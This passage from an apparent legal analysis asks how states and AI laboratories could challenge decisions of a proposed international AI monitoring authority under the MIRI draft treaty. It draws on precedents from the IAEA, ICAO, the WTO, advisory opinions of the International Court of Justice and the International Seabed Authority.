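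Fisher and Mayhew think both sides have too much to lose from a formal dispute. A defeated state might look petulant, while a defeated agency would lose credibility and might attract weak claims from other governments. Fisher and Mayhew would still keep the clause for cases such as a state obstructing inspectors over a long period. So far, governments have preferred to negotiate in private.

### Iran's objections

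On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Twenty-two governments voted in favour, one voted against and 12 abstained, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). In 2006 the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which later imposed sanctions.

The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) reproduces the model's paragraphs 19 and 22 as Articles 19 and 22. Iran objected in a letter that the United Nations (2008) circulated, arguing that Article 19 allows a referral to the Security Council only after the Board has found that it cannot verify non-diversion. Iran maintained that the Board had never made such a finding, and pointed out that the agency's Director General had repeatedly reported no diversion of declared material.

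The agency's legal adviser read the agreement differently. In a statement from the IAEA (2009), he said that the Board determines whether a breach is serious enough to prevent verification. He added that "non-compliance" has only its ordinary meaning and does not oblige the Board to respond in any particular way. Arbitrators routinely settle disagreements between parties to a treaty about what an article requires, but none ever heard this one.

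Iran might have been able to take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal. Fisher and Mayhew believe that the exception for Article 19 findings ruled this out, but the 2005 resolution based its finding of non-compliance on the agency's Statute and did not cite Article 19. If Iran was right that the Board had made no Article 19 finding, the exception did not apply, and Iran could have named an arbitrator. If the agency refused to name its own, Iran could have asked the President of the ICJ to appoint one. Iran never tried, perhaps because it expected to lose and could keep calling the finding political as long as no judge had upheld it.

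The Board next found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns uranium particles that inspectors had found at places Iran had not declared. In a separate paragraph, the Board also found, citing Article 19, that the agency could not verify non-diversion. UN Geneva (2025) reported 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions. Iran International reported that Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organization called the resolution politically motivated and "lacking technical and legal foundation". This time, because of the Article 19 finding, Iran clearly had no right to put that objection to a tribunal.

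Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding seemed to mark the start of a serious escalation. People had been expecting an attack before the Board met, so the vote may not have caused it. The timing still matters for the MIRI draft treaty, under which a finding of breach could also lead to military strikes. A tribunal on the safeguards model can take 60 days just to assemble, so it would not have been in place before the bombing started.

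After another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The agency stopped almost all its safeguards work in Iran after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). In a resolution of 10 June 2026, adopted by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, the Board repeated that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The Board had still not decided when to report to the Security Council.

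The 2026 resolution blames Iran for withholding information and access, but some of the uncertainty must come from the war. Fisher and Mayhew had warned that paragraph 19 is worded broadly enough to cover a state whose facilities are in a war zone that inspectors cannot safely enter. An independent reviewer could have distinguished what Iran refused to show from what nobody could reach, but Iran can only ask the Board.

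### Chemical weapons: a court only if both sides agree

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes* covers disputes between member states and between a state and the OPCW. The parties must consult and may choose any peaceful method, including referral to the ICJ "by mutual consent", so either state can block a referral. A state cannot take a dispute with the OPCW to the ICJ, even if the OPCW agrees.

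The OPCW's executive council may offer its good offices, which means acting as a go-between. It may also call on the parties to start a procedure of their choice and recommend a time limit. The conference of all member states may discuss the dispute and set up a body to help settle it. The council and the conference can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes them to. But Article XIV does not authorize the council or the conference to impose a settlement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar clause, and *Article VI*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists' website, makes the same point about it.

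The last paragraph of Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention preserves the separate rules on inspections and sanctions, so a dispute does not delay inspections or sanctions. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote after OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Syria denied the charge and could argue against the suspension in the conference of member states, but it had no right to take the question to court.

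Scher and colleagues adapted the convention's rules and halved its ten-day deadline for answering a concern, because digital developments spread quickly. They also left out the court, but a small state loses less from this than it might seem. Under a clause like Article XIV, Brazil could sue the United States only with American consent, and two governments that both want to go to court can agree to do so without any clause.

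### Civil aviation: a real appeal

Under Article 84 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), if states cannot settle a disagreement about the convention by negotiation, any of them may ask the ICAO Council to decide it. The Council consists of 36 governments, and no party to the dispute may vote. The loser may appeal to the International Court of Justice or to an arbitral tribunal that the parties agree on, but must notify the Council within 60 days of receiving notice of the decision. Neither step needs the opponent's further consent, because every state consented by joining the convention. Article 85 provides for arbitration for states that are not party to the court's statute, and if a party to the dispute fails to name an arbitrator, the President of the Council names one for it.

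Under Article 86, most appeals suspend the ruling until the appeal is decided. However, a ruling on whether an international airline is complying with the convention stays in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise.

The ICJ can hear these appeals because the opposing party is the state that won before the Council, not ICAO. The judges still decide whether the Council was right. The arrangement's weakness is that it requires a disagreement between two states. A government that objects to something ICAO did on its own initiative cannot appeal under Article 84, because there is no opposing state.

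Foysal's *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* counts five such proceedings at the court. Three have ended in judgments. In the first, in 1972, India failed to stop the Council from hearing Pakistan's complaint about a ban on overflights. The other two judgments concern Qatar. Iran and the United States settled a fourth case in 1996, over the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and one case is still pending.

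#### Qatar's closed airspace

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to its aircraft. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council that October. The four states objected that the dispute was really about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation body had no authority to judge, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. On 29 June 2018 the Council rejected these objections in a secret ballot without giving reasons. The four states appealed to the ICJ within a week.

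The court ruled for Qatar in two judgments on 14 July 2020. It held that a dispute about closed airspace is still a dispute about aviation even when it grows out of a wider conflict. The same objection would come up under an AI treaty, where a government could claim that an argument about chips was really about national security. The judges saw no fundamental unfairness in the secret ballot, since whether the Council had jurisdiction was a legal question they could answer themselves. But they told the Council that written reasons would help them in any future appeal.

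By then, more than three years after the closure, Qatar had won only confirmation that the Council could hear its complaint. A political deal reopened the airspace in January 2021, and the Council never ruled on whether the closure had been lawful.

#### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands held Russia responsible in 2018 and tried to negotiate, but Russia left the talks in 2020. In March 2022 the two states took the dispute to the ICAO Council, relying on the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, according to the American Society of International Law. The Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* records that the Council then confirmed its power to hear the case.

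On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken its obligations, the first time it had decided the substance of a dispute between member states (ICAO 2025). It adopted the formal decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September. AP (2025) reports that Russia contests the Council's jurisdiction, its choice of law and its findings of fact, and also alleges "fatal procedural violations". The appeal was still pending in December 2025 (Foysal 2025). The Qatar appeals took two years, although they dealt only with jurisdiction. At that pace the ICJ would decide in the autumn of 2027, thirteen years after the crash. Article 86 suspends the Council's ruling until the ICJ decides.

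Russia called the ruling a "pre-arranged decision" that the Council had taken for political reasons, as Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal* reports. Iran said much the same about the IAEA's Board, but Russia, unlike Iran, can put its complaint to judges. The charge of political bias will carry much less weight with other governments if the judges uphold the ruling. But if they find that the Council ignored evidence, Australia and the Netherlands will lose a ruling they spent three years obtaining. Nobody yet knows how closely the court will examine the facts, because all its earlier judgments in ICAO appeals were about jurisdiction.

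### How governments avoid or disable review

A government can join a treaty but refuse its dispute clause by making a reservation, a formal statement on joining that it does not accept a particular provision. The Genocide Convention lets any party take another to the ICJ, but the United States joined on condition that it must consent to each case, and China rejected the clause. When Yugoslavia sued the United States in April 1999 over NATO's bombing campaign, the court removed the case from its list within five weeks because of the American reservation. In a 2006 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the court confirmed that such reservations are valid, reasoning that they limit who may judge a state but do not change its duty not to commit genocide.

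Negotiators can forbid reservations, as they did for the articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could do that with little opposition because the convention makes referral to the ICJ optional. If an AI treaty contained a compulsory dispute clause and banned reservations to it, some governments might not join.

A government can also accept a review body and later stop it from working. Many lawyers considered the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) the strongest in international law. A panel ruled on a trade complaint, and the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard cases in groups of three. The WTO's member governments appointed those seven by consensus, so a single government could block an appointment.

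In 2017 the United States began blocking all appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. It complained that the body exceeded its mandate, treated its own past decisions as binding precedent and missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. Other governments shared some of these complaints but wanted to fix the system while it kept running. An appeal requires three members, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

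Governments can still appeal a WTO panel's ruling, although nobody is there to hear the appeal. Members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the losing side can block it indefinitely by appealing. In December 2022 a panel upheld China's complaint about American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed in January 2023, and the ruling never took effect. The European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

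The WTO's appeals system failed because an appeal suspended the ruling and a member could block the appointment of the judges needed to hear it. An AI treaty with both features would let any government that could block appointments escape every ruling against it. The nuclear safeguards model avoids this problem because the President of the ICJ can fill an empty seat without either party's consent.

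### What these clauses would reach in the MIRI draft

The table applies each clause to five kinds of ruling that the MIRI draft would allow, assuming that Brazil is the state that objects.

| Ruling | Arbitration on the nuclear safeguards model | Clause on the chemical weapons model | Appeal on the aviation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Yes, but the inspection goes ahead in the meantime | Talks with the authority; a court only against the state that asked for the inspection, if it agrees | Only if Brazil brings a dispute with that state to the council and loses |
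| Order to switch off chips whose use the authority cannot verify | No, if the exception for failed verification covers it | Talks with the authority | No, because there is no opposing state |
| Pause of a training run, or a ban on a line of research | Yes | Talks with the authority | No, because there is no opposing state |
| Finding of breach after another state's complaint | No, if the exception covers such findings | A court, if the other state agrees | Yes |
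| Council's approval of a strike on a Brazilian data centre | Against the authority, but not against the state that attacked | A court, if the attacker agrees | Yes, once the council has ruled on Brazil's complaint |

No single clause covers all five. Arbitration on the safeguards model would cover the technical body's everyday decisions, such as whether a new training method falls into a prohibited category. An appeal on the aviation model would cover accusations between governments. Some decisions are hard to classify. If the American inspectors refused to approve a training run, Brazil's dispute might be with the United States rather than the authority, and a clause that allowed claims only against the authority might not cover it.

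A council made up of the United States and China would probably not accept these procedures for disputes between the two of them. The Soviet Union and the United States sent disputes under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to a joint commission of their own officials, with no judge. Each country would also have a veto in the council, so neither would need an appeal.

They might accept arbitration with third states over routine decisions. Both have long had seats on the IAEA's Board, and in half a century no state has used the arbitration clause against the agency, so the concession would seem to carry little risk. It could also help recruit members. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join and propose to attract reluctant ones with security and access to AI infrastructure. A government deciding whether to hand over control of its data centres might reasonably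 ask for a tribunal as well. The two powers would almost certainly insist on the safeguards exception, however, and Brazil would then be in Iran's position if the council found it in breach.

An appeal on the aviation model would be much harder to win support for, and it would fit the draft badly. An appeal requires a decision, and an American veto could keep the council from ever ruling on an American strike. Borrowing the ICAO rule that parties to a dispute may not vote would prevent that veto, but China alone would then judge the United States, and nobody could vote in a dispute between the two powers.

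The earlier version of the draft avoids this problem because its council has fifteen members, so thirteen could still vote on a dispute between the other two, and the loser could appeal. But copying Article 86 would still defeat the drafters' purpose, because a country that the council had found to be training a dangerous system could continue for two years while the ICJ considered its appeal. Following the article's exception for airlines, an order to stop a training run could instead stay in force during the appeal, while an order to destroy chips would be suspended until the court ruled, because the destruction could not be reversed.

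## Asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion

An appeal on the aviation model needs an opposing state, so it would not help Brazil if the monitoring authority itself had halted a training run. An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could help, but the laboratory would first have to persuade the Brazilian government to seek one, and Brazil would then have to win a vote in a body entitled to request it.

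The court answers questions of law, so it is better placed to decide what a treaty means than whether engineers misread a log. The MIRI draft treaty would give it plenty to interpret. Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, Scher and colleagues set a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of any AI "created before this Agreement entered into force". Suppose a Brazilian laboratory is halfway through a run when the treaty takes effect, with 4 × 10²³ operations done and 4 × 10²³ left. If a half-trained model already counts as "created", the laboratory must abandon the run, because the remaining training exceeds the lower limit. If it doesn't, the whole run stays below 10²⁴ and inspectors may approve it. An inspection cannot settle which reading is correct, and the same question would come up in every country with a run in progress.

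### Who can ask and who can take part

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the court "any legal question". Other bodies authorized by the Assembly may ask only legal questions about their own activities. Most of these bodies are specialized agencies, which are independent organizations tied to the UN by agreement. According to *Second report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2024), a study for the UN's International Law Commission, the authorized bodies include 15 specialized agencies and the IAEA. The OPCW is not authorized.

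The General Assembly can request an opinion by a simple majority of the members voting, and abstentions do not count. In December 1994, it voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the court about the legality of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed the request, but no state has a veto in the Assembly. So the United States and China, despite their vetoes in the MIRI draft's executive council, could not stop the Assembly from asking whether one of the council's decisions was lawful.

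Article 65 of the court's Statute requires a written request with an exact statement of the question. The judges may still restate the question, so a government that gets a narrow one through a vote cannot be sure the answer will be as limited. In 1980, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) were arguing about moving a regional office out of Egypt, and the organization asked the court whether a notice clause in its agreement with Egypt applied. The judges decided that the real question was under what conditions the office could leave, and answered that WHO and Egypt had to negotiate in good faith.

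When a request arrives, the court notifies all states entitled to appear before it and decides which states and intergovernmental organizations are likely to have useful information. Those it selects may file written statements and speak at any hearing. According to the International Court of Justice's guide to the procedure, *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023), non-governmental organizations may only submit a document, which the court keeps outside the case file in a designated place at its seat, where governments can read and cite it. The guide includes no procedure for companies, so a laboratory would have to persuade its government to present its arguments.

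The court may decline to answer a question that falls within its powers, but only for "compelling reasons", and it has never done so.

### The right-to-strike request

Private groups vote alongside governments in the International Labour Organization (ILO). Its Governing Body consists of 28 governments, 14 representatives of employers and 14 of workers. For decades they disagreed about whether Convention No. 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association, protects the right to strike. The treaty doesn't mention strikes, but an ILO committee had treated them as an essential part of trade union rights since 1952, and other supervisory bodies came to agree. Employers disputed this reading.

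On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted 33 to 21, with two abstentions, to ask the court whether the convention protects the right to strike (International Labour Organization, 2023). Seven governments, including China and Russia, sided with the employers, according to The Geneva Observer's *Seized by the ILO, the International Court of Justice Will Rule*. The ILO had never before asked this court to interpret a labour convention, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike* notes.

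The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes an unusually open procedure. Because employers and workers help to run the ILO, the judges invited six non-governmental organizations with formal status there to make written contributions. The International Organisation of Employers and Business Africa both did so, and also spoke at the hearings in October 2025. An association of AI companies could expect the same treatment only if the monitoring authority gave industry a formal role.

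One participant urged the judges not to answer, arguing that employers and workers had not both consented to a ruling and that the ILO had its own ways of resolving the matter. The judges disagreed, noting the long efforts to settle the question inside the ILO and finding that its rules do not require anyone to exhaust internal procedures first. A treaty for an AI authority could impose such a requirement, but that would make a slow procedure slower.

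On 21 May 2026 the court held, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges said they could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies. An AI authority's technical staff might claim similar weight for their reading of the word "created", but the ILO bodies had decades of published reasoning behind them.

The opinion does not decide the scope of the right to strike or the conditions for using it (Mishra, 2026, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*). A government that wants to ban strikes in hospitals still does not know whether it may. The Governing Body was due to consider what to do next at its November 2026 session, according to the Third World Network.

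### When the court reviewed an organization's own acts

The ILO question was about what a treaty requires of states. In other cases the court has examined an organization's own actions, and the earliest of these involving an agency is still the clearest success.

The founding convention of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, provided for a safety committee of 14 members, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* recounts that the Assembly held the first election on 15 January 1959 and did not elect Liberia or Panama, although both ranked among the top eight by registered tonnage. Much of that tonnage belonged to foreigners who had registered their ships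 there for convenience, and the traditional shipping nations did not regard either country as a real ship-owning nation.

Four days later the same Assembly agreed to ask the court whether the committee complied with the convention. The question was general, but the judges treated it as being about Liberia and Panama. On 8 June 1960 they ruled by nine votes to five that the committee did not comply. The majority held that the Assembly had to follow the wording of the convention. A dissenting judge objected that voters must be free to choose, and that no legal test can establish which country has an important interest in maritime safety. At its next session the Assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one, which included Liberia but not Panama.

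A court with binding powers could not have achieved much more for Liberia. But the other members had asked for the advice, and to comply they only had to give up a committee seat. The United States would find it harder to accept an opinion that it should reopen a rival's data centres.

#### The presumption that an act is valid

Two years later the court considered a dispute over the cost of UN peacekeeping in Egypt and the Congo. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, and some members refused to pay because they thought the UN had exceeded its powers. The General Assembly asked the court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which all members must share.

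In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the judges answered yes. They reasoned that if an action appears appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes, it is presumed to be within the UN's powers. A challenger therefore has to show why the action was unlawful, even if the organization cannot point to an article that expressly permits it.

This presumption would greatly favour an AI monitoring authority, because the council in the MIRI draft could plausibly connect almost any restriction on chips or research to the purpose of preventing superintelligence. Liberia won because the convention contained a definite rule about the eight largest nations. A state objecting to an AI authority would likewise do much better to cite a definite rule, such as the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, than to complain that the council had been unreasonable.

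The General Assembly accepted the opinion on peacekeeping, but the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. The United States wanted to take away the Soviet vote in the Assembly over the arrears, and members avoided formal votes for most of the 1964 session so that they would not have to decide the matter. The United States dropped its demand in 1965.

#### A question from the wrong organization

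In May 1993 WHO's assembly asked the court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, including WHO's constitution. On 8 July 1996 the court refused to answer. An agency's request must meet three conditions: the General Assembly has authorized the agency to ask, the question is legal, and it arises within the scope of the agency's activities. WHO's request failed the third. WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but in the judges' view those effects are the same whether or not the use of the weapons is lawful. On the same day the court answered a question about nuclear weapons from the General Assembly, because the General Assembly's right to ask has no such limit.

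A state that failed to get its question through an AI authority might turn to a friendlier agency, but under the Court's 1996 refusal, an agency can only ask about matters within its own field of work. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, could ask about the radio spectrum, but could hardly ask whether a half-trained model counts as "created". It would be safer for the state to seek a request from the General Assembly.

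### Opinions that the parties must accept

States can agree in a treaty to treat an advisory opinion as final. Section 30 of the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities does this for disputes between the UN and a member. It provides for a request to the court for an opinion on any legal question involved, which both sides must accept as "decisive". The opinion is still only advice under the court's Statute, and the duty to follow it comes from the convention. A treaty can therefore bind an organization to the court's opinion even though the organization cannot be a party to a case.

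The UN used the clause in a dispute with Malaysia. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, gave an interview that cast doubt on Malaysia's courts. Several plaintiffs sued him in Malaysia for defamation. The UN said he was immune because he had spoken as its expert, but the Malaysian courts let the suits continue. In August 1998 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Court for an advisory opinion.

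The judges held in April 1999 that Cumaraswamy was immune and that the Malaysian government had to pass the opinion on to its courts. Malaysia had promised to treat the opinion as decisive, but the last suits continued until the plaintiffs withdrew them in 2001. Reinisch knows of no other opinion the court has given under such a clause, although several treaties contain one.

A government can refuse the clause when it joins the treaty, as Romania did, but it cannot stop the UN from asking the Court for an ordinary advisory opinion. In 1989 the Economic and Social Council asked whether the immunities convention protected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who was preparing a human rights report for the UN and whom his government would not allow to travel. Romania objected that it had never consented, but the Court answered because the UN had requested advice rather than a decision on a dispute. It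 found in December 1989 that the convention protected him. The Romanian regime fell a week later, so it is unclear whether the opinion alone would have freed him.

Section 30 has one serious gap from a state's point of view, because a UN body must still submit the request and the convention does not provide for what happens if none does. A 1986 convention on treaties with international organizations, which is not yet in force, deals with this problem for certain disputes about whether a treaty is valid by sending them to arbitration if the request for an opinion fails.

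### After the Security Council has acted

An AI dispute could also reach the Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member. The MIRI draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before a state uses force, and Scher and colleagues expect that the executive council's recommendations could also go to the Security Council. Useful review would then be much less likely, as Libya found after the Lockerbie bombing.

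In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans and demanded their surrender. Libya replied that the Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against aircraft, allowed it to try the men itself, and in March 1992 it sued both countries at the ICJ. On 31 March, three days after the court's first hearings ended, the Security Council adopted Resolution 748, which required Libya to comply and imposed sanctions.

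On 14 April the judges refused to protect Libya while the case continued. They reasoned that all three countries had to carry out the Council's decisions, and that under Article 103 of the Charter this duty overrides their rights under any other treaty. The judges said this was a preliminary view and did not decide the resolution's final legal effect. In 1998 they rejected the American argument that Libya's only dispute was with the Council, and allowed the case to proceed. The parties settled in 2003, after a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands tried the two suspects, so the ICJ never decided whether it could declare a Council resolution unlawful.

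The other evidence is mixed. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the court said it had no power of judicial review over UN organs, but then considered the objections to the resolutions before it. In a separate opinion in 1993, Judge Elihu Lauterpacht wrote that the Security Council's arms embargo on Yugoslavia might have made UN members unwitting accomplices in genocide in Bosnia. He suggested that the court could at least draw the Council's attention to the problem without annulling the resolution.

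Suppose the executive council of an AI authority found Brazil in breach and the Security Council then ordered Brazil to surrender its chips. Under the reasoning in Lockerbie, Brazil's rights under the AI treaty would have to give way to that order, at least until a final judgment. The General Assembly could still ask the Court whether the original finding was correct, but an answer in Brazil's favour would not lift the order. Brazil would therefore need the opinion before the case was referred to the Security Council, which can act in days. The United States and China could veto any such order against themselves.

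### How long an answer takes

The table counts from the vote to request an opinion until the court's answer.

| Question | Who asked | Vote to ask | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition of the maritime safety committee | Assembly of the maritime organization | 19 January 1959 | 8 June 1960 | Nearly 17 months |
| Peacekeeping costs | General Assembly | 20 December 1961 | 20 July 1962 | 7 months |
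| American duty to arbitrate over the UN headquarters | General Assembly | 2 March 1988 | 26 April 1988 | 8 weeks |
| Use of nuclear weapons | WHO | 14 May 1993 | 8 July 1996 (refused) | Nearly 38 months |
| Cumaraswamy's immunity | Economic and Social Council | 5 August 1998 | 29 April 1999 | Nearly 9 months |
| Israel's obligations towards the UN | General Assembly | 19 December 2024 | 22 October 2025 | 10 months |
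| Right to strike | ILO | 10 November 2023 | 21 May 2026 | 30 months |

The 1988 opinion came quickly because it concerned one narrow point and a deadline was approaching. The US Congress had passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York, with effect from 21 March 1988. The UN believed that the law violated its headquarters agreement with the United States, under which disputes go to three arbitrators. The General Assembly asked only whether the United States had to accept arbitration, and the judges unanimously answered that it did. The US government went to an American court instead of arbitrating. In June a federal judge ruled that the law did not apply to the mission, which stayed open.

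The Court does not always answer urgent requests quickly. The ILO also requested an urgent answer, but more than 30 states and organizations filed written statements, and the hearings opened almost two years after the request. The General Assembly got its opinion on Israel in ten months. The judges found that Israel had to facilitate UN relief for Palestinians in the occupied territory, including aid from the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees, but Israel rejected the opinion.

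Even eight weeks is too slow for a challenge inspection that begins within 24 hours. Requesting an opinion also does not suspend the authority's decision, so the authority could carry it out in the meantime. The procedure suits questions that will come up repeatedly for years. An opinion on half-trained models would come too late for the first laboratory, which might already have lost its training run, but all other laboratories and inspectors would know which limit applied.

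### What an AI authority would need

An AI authority's own treaty could not give it the right to request an advisory opinion, so it would need authorization from the UN General Assembly. The authority could become a specialized agency, as the ILO did in 1946 through an agreement with the UN that included the authorization. It could also get authorization without formally becoming a specialized agency, as the IAEA has. Without authorization, it would have to ask a UN body to submit its question, as the members of the International Criminal Court must, and that body could refuse.

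The treaty would also have to specify who inside the authority can start a request. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto any question about a decision it had supported. The treaty could instead oblige the authority to forward a question whenever, say, ten parties supported it, or let an independent committee decide which questions to forward. The UN once had a committee that referred challenges against judgments in staff disputes to the court, so there is a precedent for an indirect route for private complaints.

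Finally, the treaty would need a clause on the opinion's effect. Using the wording of section 30 would make the opinion binding on both the authority and its members, and a fallback to arbitration, like the one in the 1986 convention, would cover a request that never reached the court. The United States and China would probably resist such a clause.

They could not close the route through the General Assembly, which would remain open even if the authority had no link to the UN. The court's opinion would not be binding, but the Assembly can put political weight behind it. In May 2026 it endorsed the court's 2025 opinion on climate change by 141 votes to eight, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2026). Brazil might well find a majority for a question about the rights of every country that hosts data centres, but it would have more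 trouble finding one for a question that mattered only to a single company.

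## How a regulated company challenges an international authority

A company can ask its own government to bring a claim for it. Under diplomatic protection, a state may treat an injury to one of its nationals as an injury to itself and claim against the state or international organization that caused it. In 1965, for example, the UN paid Belgium $1.5 million for harm to Belgians during its operation in the Congo. But the claim belongs to the government, which may refuse to bring it or give it up in exchange for something else. The company must also normally try the local courts first. Usually only the state where a company is registered can claim for it. In 1970 the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim for the Belgian shareholders of Barcelona Traction, a power company operating in Spain, because the company was registered in Canada. An American cloud group that held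 its Brazilian data centre through a Brazilian subsidiary would therefore usually need Brazil to bring the claim.

A few arrangements let a regulated company bring a challenge in its own name. Mining firms can sue the organization that regulates the deep seabed, and nuclear firms and AI developers can take the European Commission to court. Similarly, in sport, a national anti-doping agency can have arbitrators decide whether it should be sanctioned.

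### Mining contractors and the International Seabed Authority

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore for minerals on the seabed beyond national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state to sponsor it. The company can sue the Seabed Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Seabed Authority approves projects, checks what contractors do and can take their rights away, much as an AI monitoring authority would do with training runs.

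Article 187 lets a contractor sue over the meaning of its contract, or over anything the Seabed Authority does or fails to do that directly affects the contractor's legitimate interests. A company refused a contract may also sue. Article 188 lets either side send a dispute about the contract to commercial arbitration. If the case depends on the meaning of the convention, the arbitrators must put that question to the Chamber and follow its answer, as *Settlement of Disputes and Advisory Opinions* sets out. Article 190 allows the sponsoring state to take part, so the company's government can support the case without bringing it.

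Article 189 bars the judges from reviewing how the Seabed Authority uses its discretionary powers or substituting their own discretion. They also may not declare one of its regulations invalid or rule that it conflicts with the convention. They can still decide whether applying a regulation to a particular contractor broke the contract or the convention, whether the Seabed Authority exceeded or misused its powers, and whether it owes damages. If an AI treaty had the same article, an operator could argue that inspectors had counted chips it had already sold, but not that the permitted number of chips was too low.

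The validity of a regulation could also come up in an advisory opinion from the Chamber. Under Article 191, the Seabed Authority's Council or Assembly may request one, but a contractor may not. The Council requested an opinion on the duties of sponsoring states in 2010 and received it nine months later.

Some protections in the convention's annexes would be valuable to a data centre operator. Except for emergency orders to protect the sea, the Seabed Authority may not carry out a fine, a suspension or the termination of a contract until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to go to court. It is liable for damage from its wrongful acts, including disclosure of trade secrets by its staff. Every member state must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court.

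#### The inquiry into Nauru Ocean Resources

The convention took effect in 1994, but no contractor sued until June 2026. The case arose because a Canadian mining group, The Metals Company, had applied to two regulators at once. Its subsidiaries Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining explore the Pacific seabed under contracts with the Seabed Authority. In 2025 the group also began seeking permission to mine under American law, through a subsidiary in the United States, which has never joined the convention. Antsygina points out in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the areas in the American application overlap substantially with those in the two contracts.

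In July 2025 the Seabed Authority's Council, made up of 36 governments, opened an inquiry into whether any contractors were breaking their obligations. It told its Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, to look especially at conduct that might undermine the treaty. All 21 contractors reported that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of a breach. In March 2026 the commission picked out NORI and its Tongan sister company for further questions. It asked whether NORI had helped anyone to take seabed minerals outside the treaty, had acted against its own exclusive rights, or had shared its exploration data. NORI had until 31 May to reply.

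Instead of answering the questions, NORI asked for the legal and factual basis of the inquiry, the criteria that applied and the procedure that would follow. The chair of the technical commission replied in May that her colleagues were not in session and that she could not speak for them. NORI filed its case on 5 June. It asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry, block any findings and stop the inquiry from affecting the renewal of its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July.

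The Seabed Authority relied on Article 189, arguing that it had discretion to decide whom to question and about what. It also argued that the case was premature because the Authority had established no facts and taken no decision.

The Chamber ruled on 18 July, six weeks after NORI filed. In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the judges said they may review the fairness of an investigation but not the choice to investigate. They described due process as "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers". They also reasoned that a company that loses the chance to be heard before a decision cannot ordinarily regain it afterwards, and that compensation may not make up for the loss.

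The judges unanimously ordered the Seabed Authority to follow due process. It had to explain its procedure and its questions well enough for NORI to give a meaningful answer within a reasonable time. The judges did not suspend the inquiry or forbid the Authority from making findings, and they told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The Tongan company obtained a similar order.

This ruling was only interim, and Antsygina notes that the Chamber could still find that Article 189 excludes the case when it decides it in full, though she thinks this unlikely. The distinction between discretion and procedure will be harder to apply later. If the technical commission gives NORI a hearing and then concludes that sharing data with a sister company was a breach, NORI will probably call its objection procedural whether or not it is.

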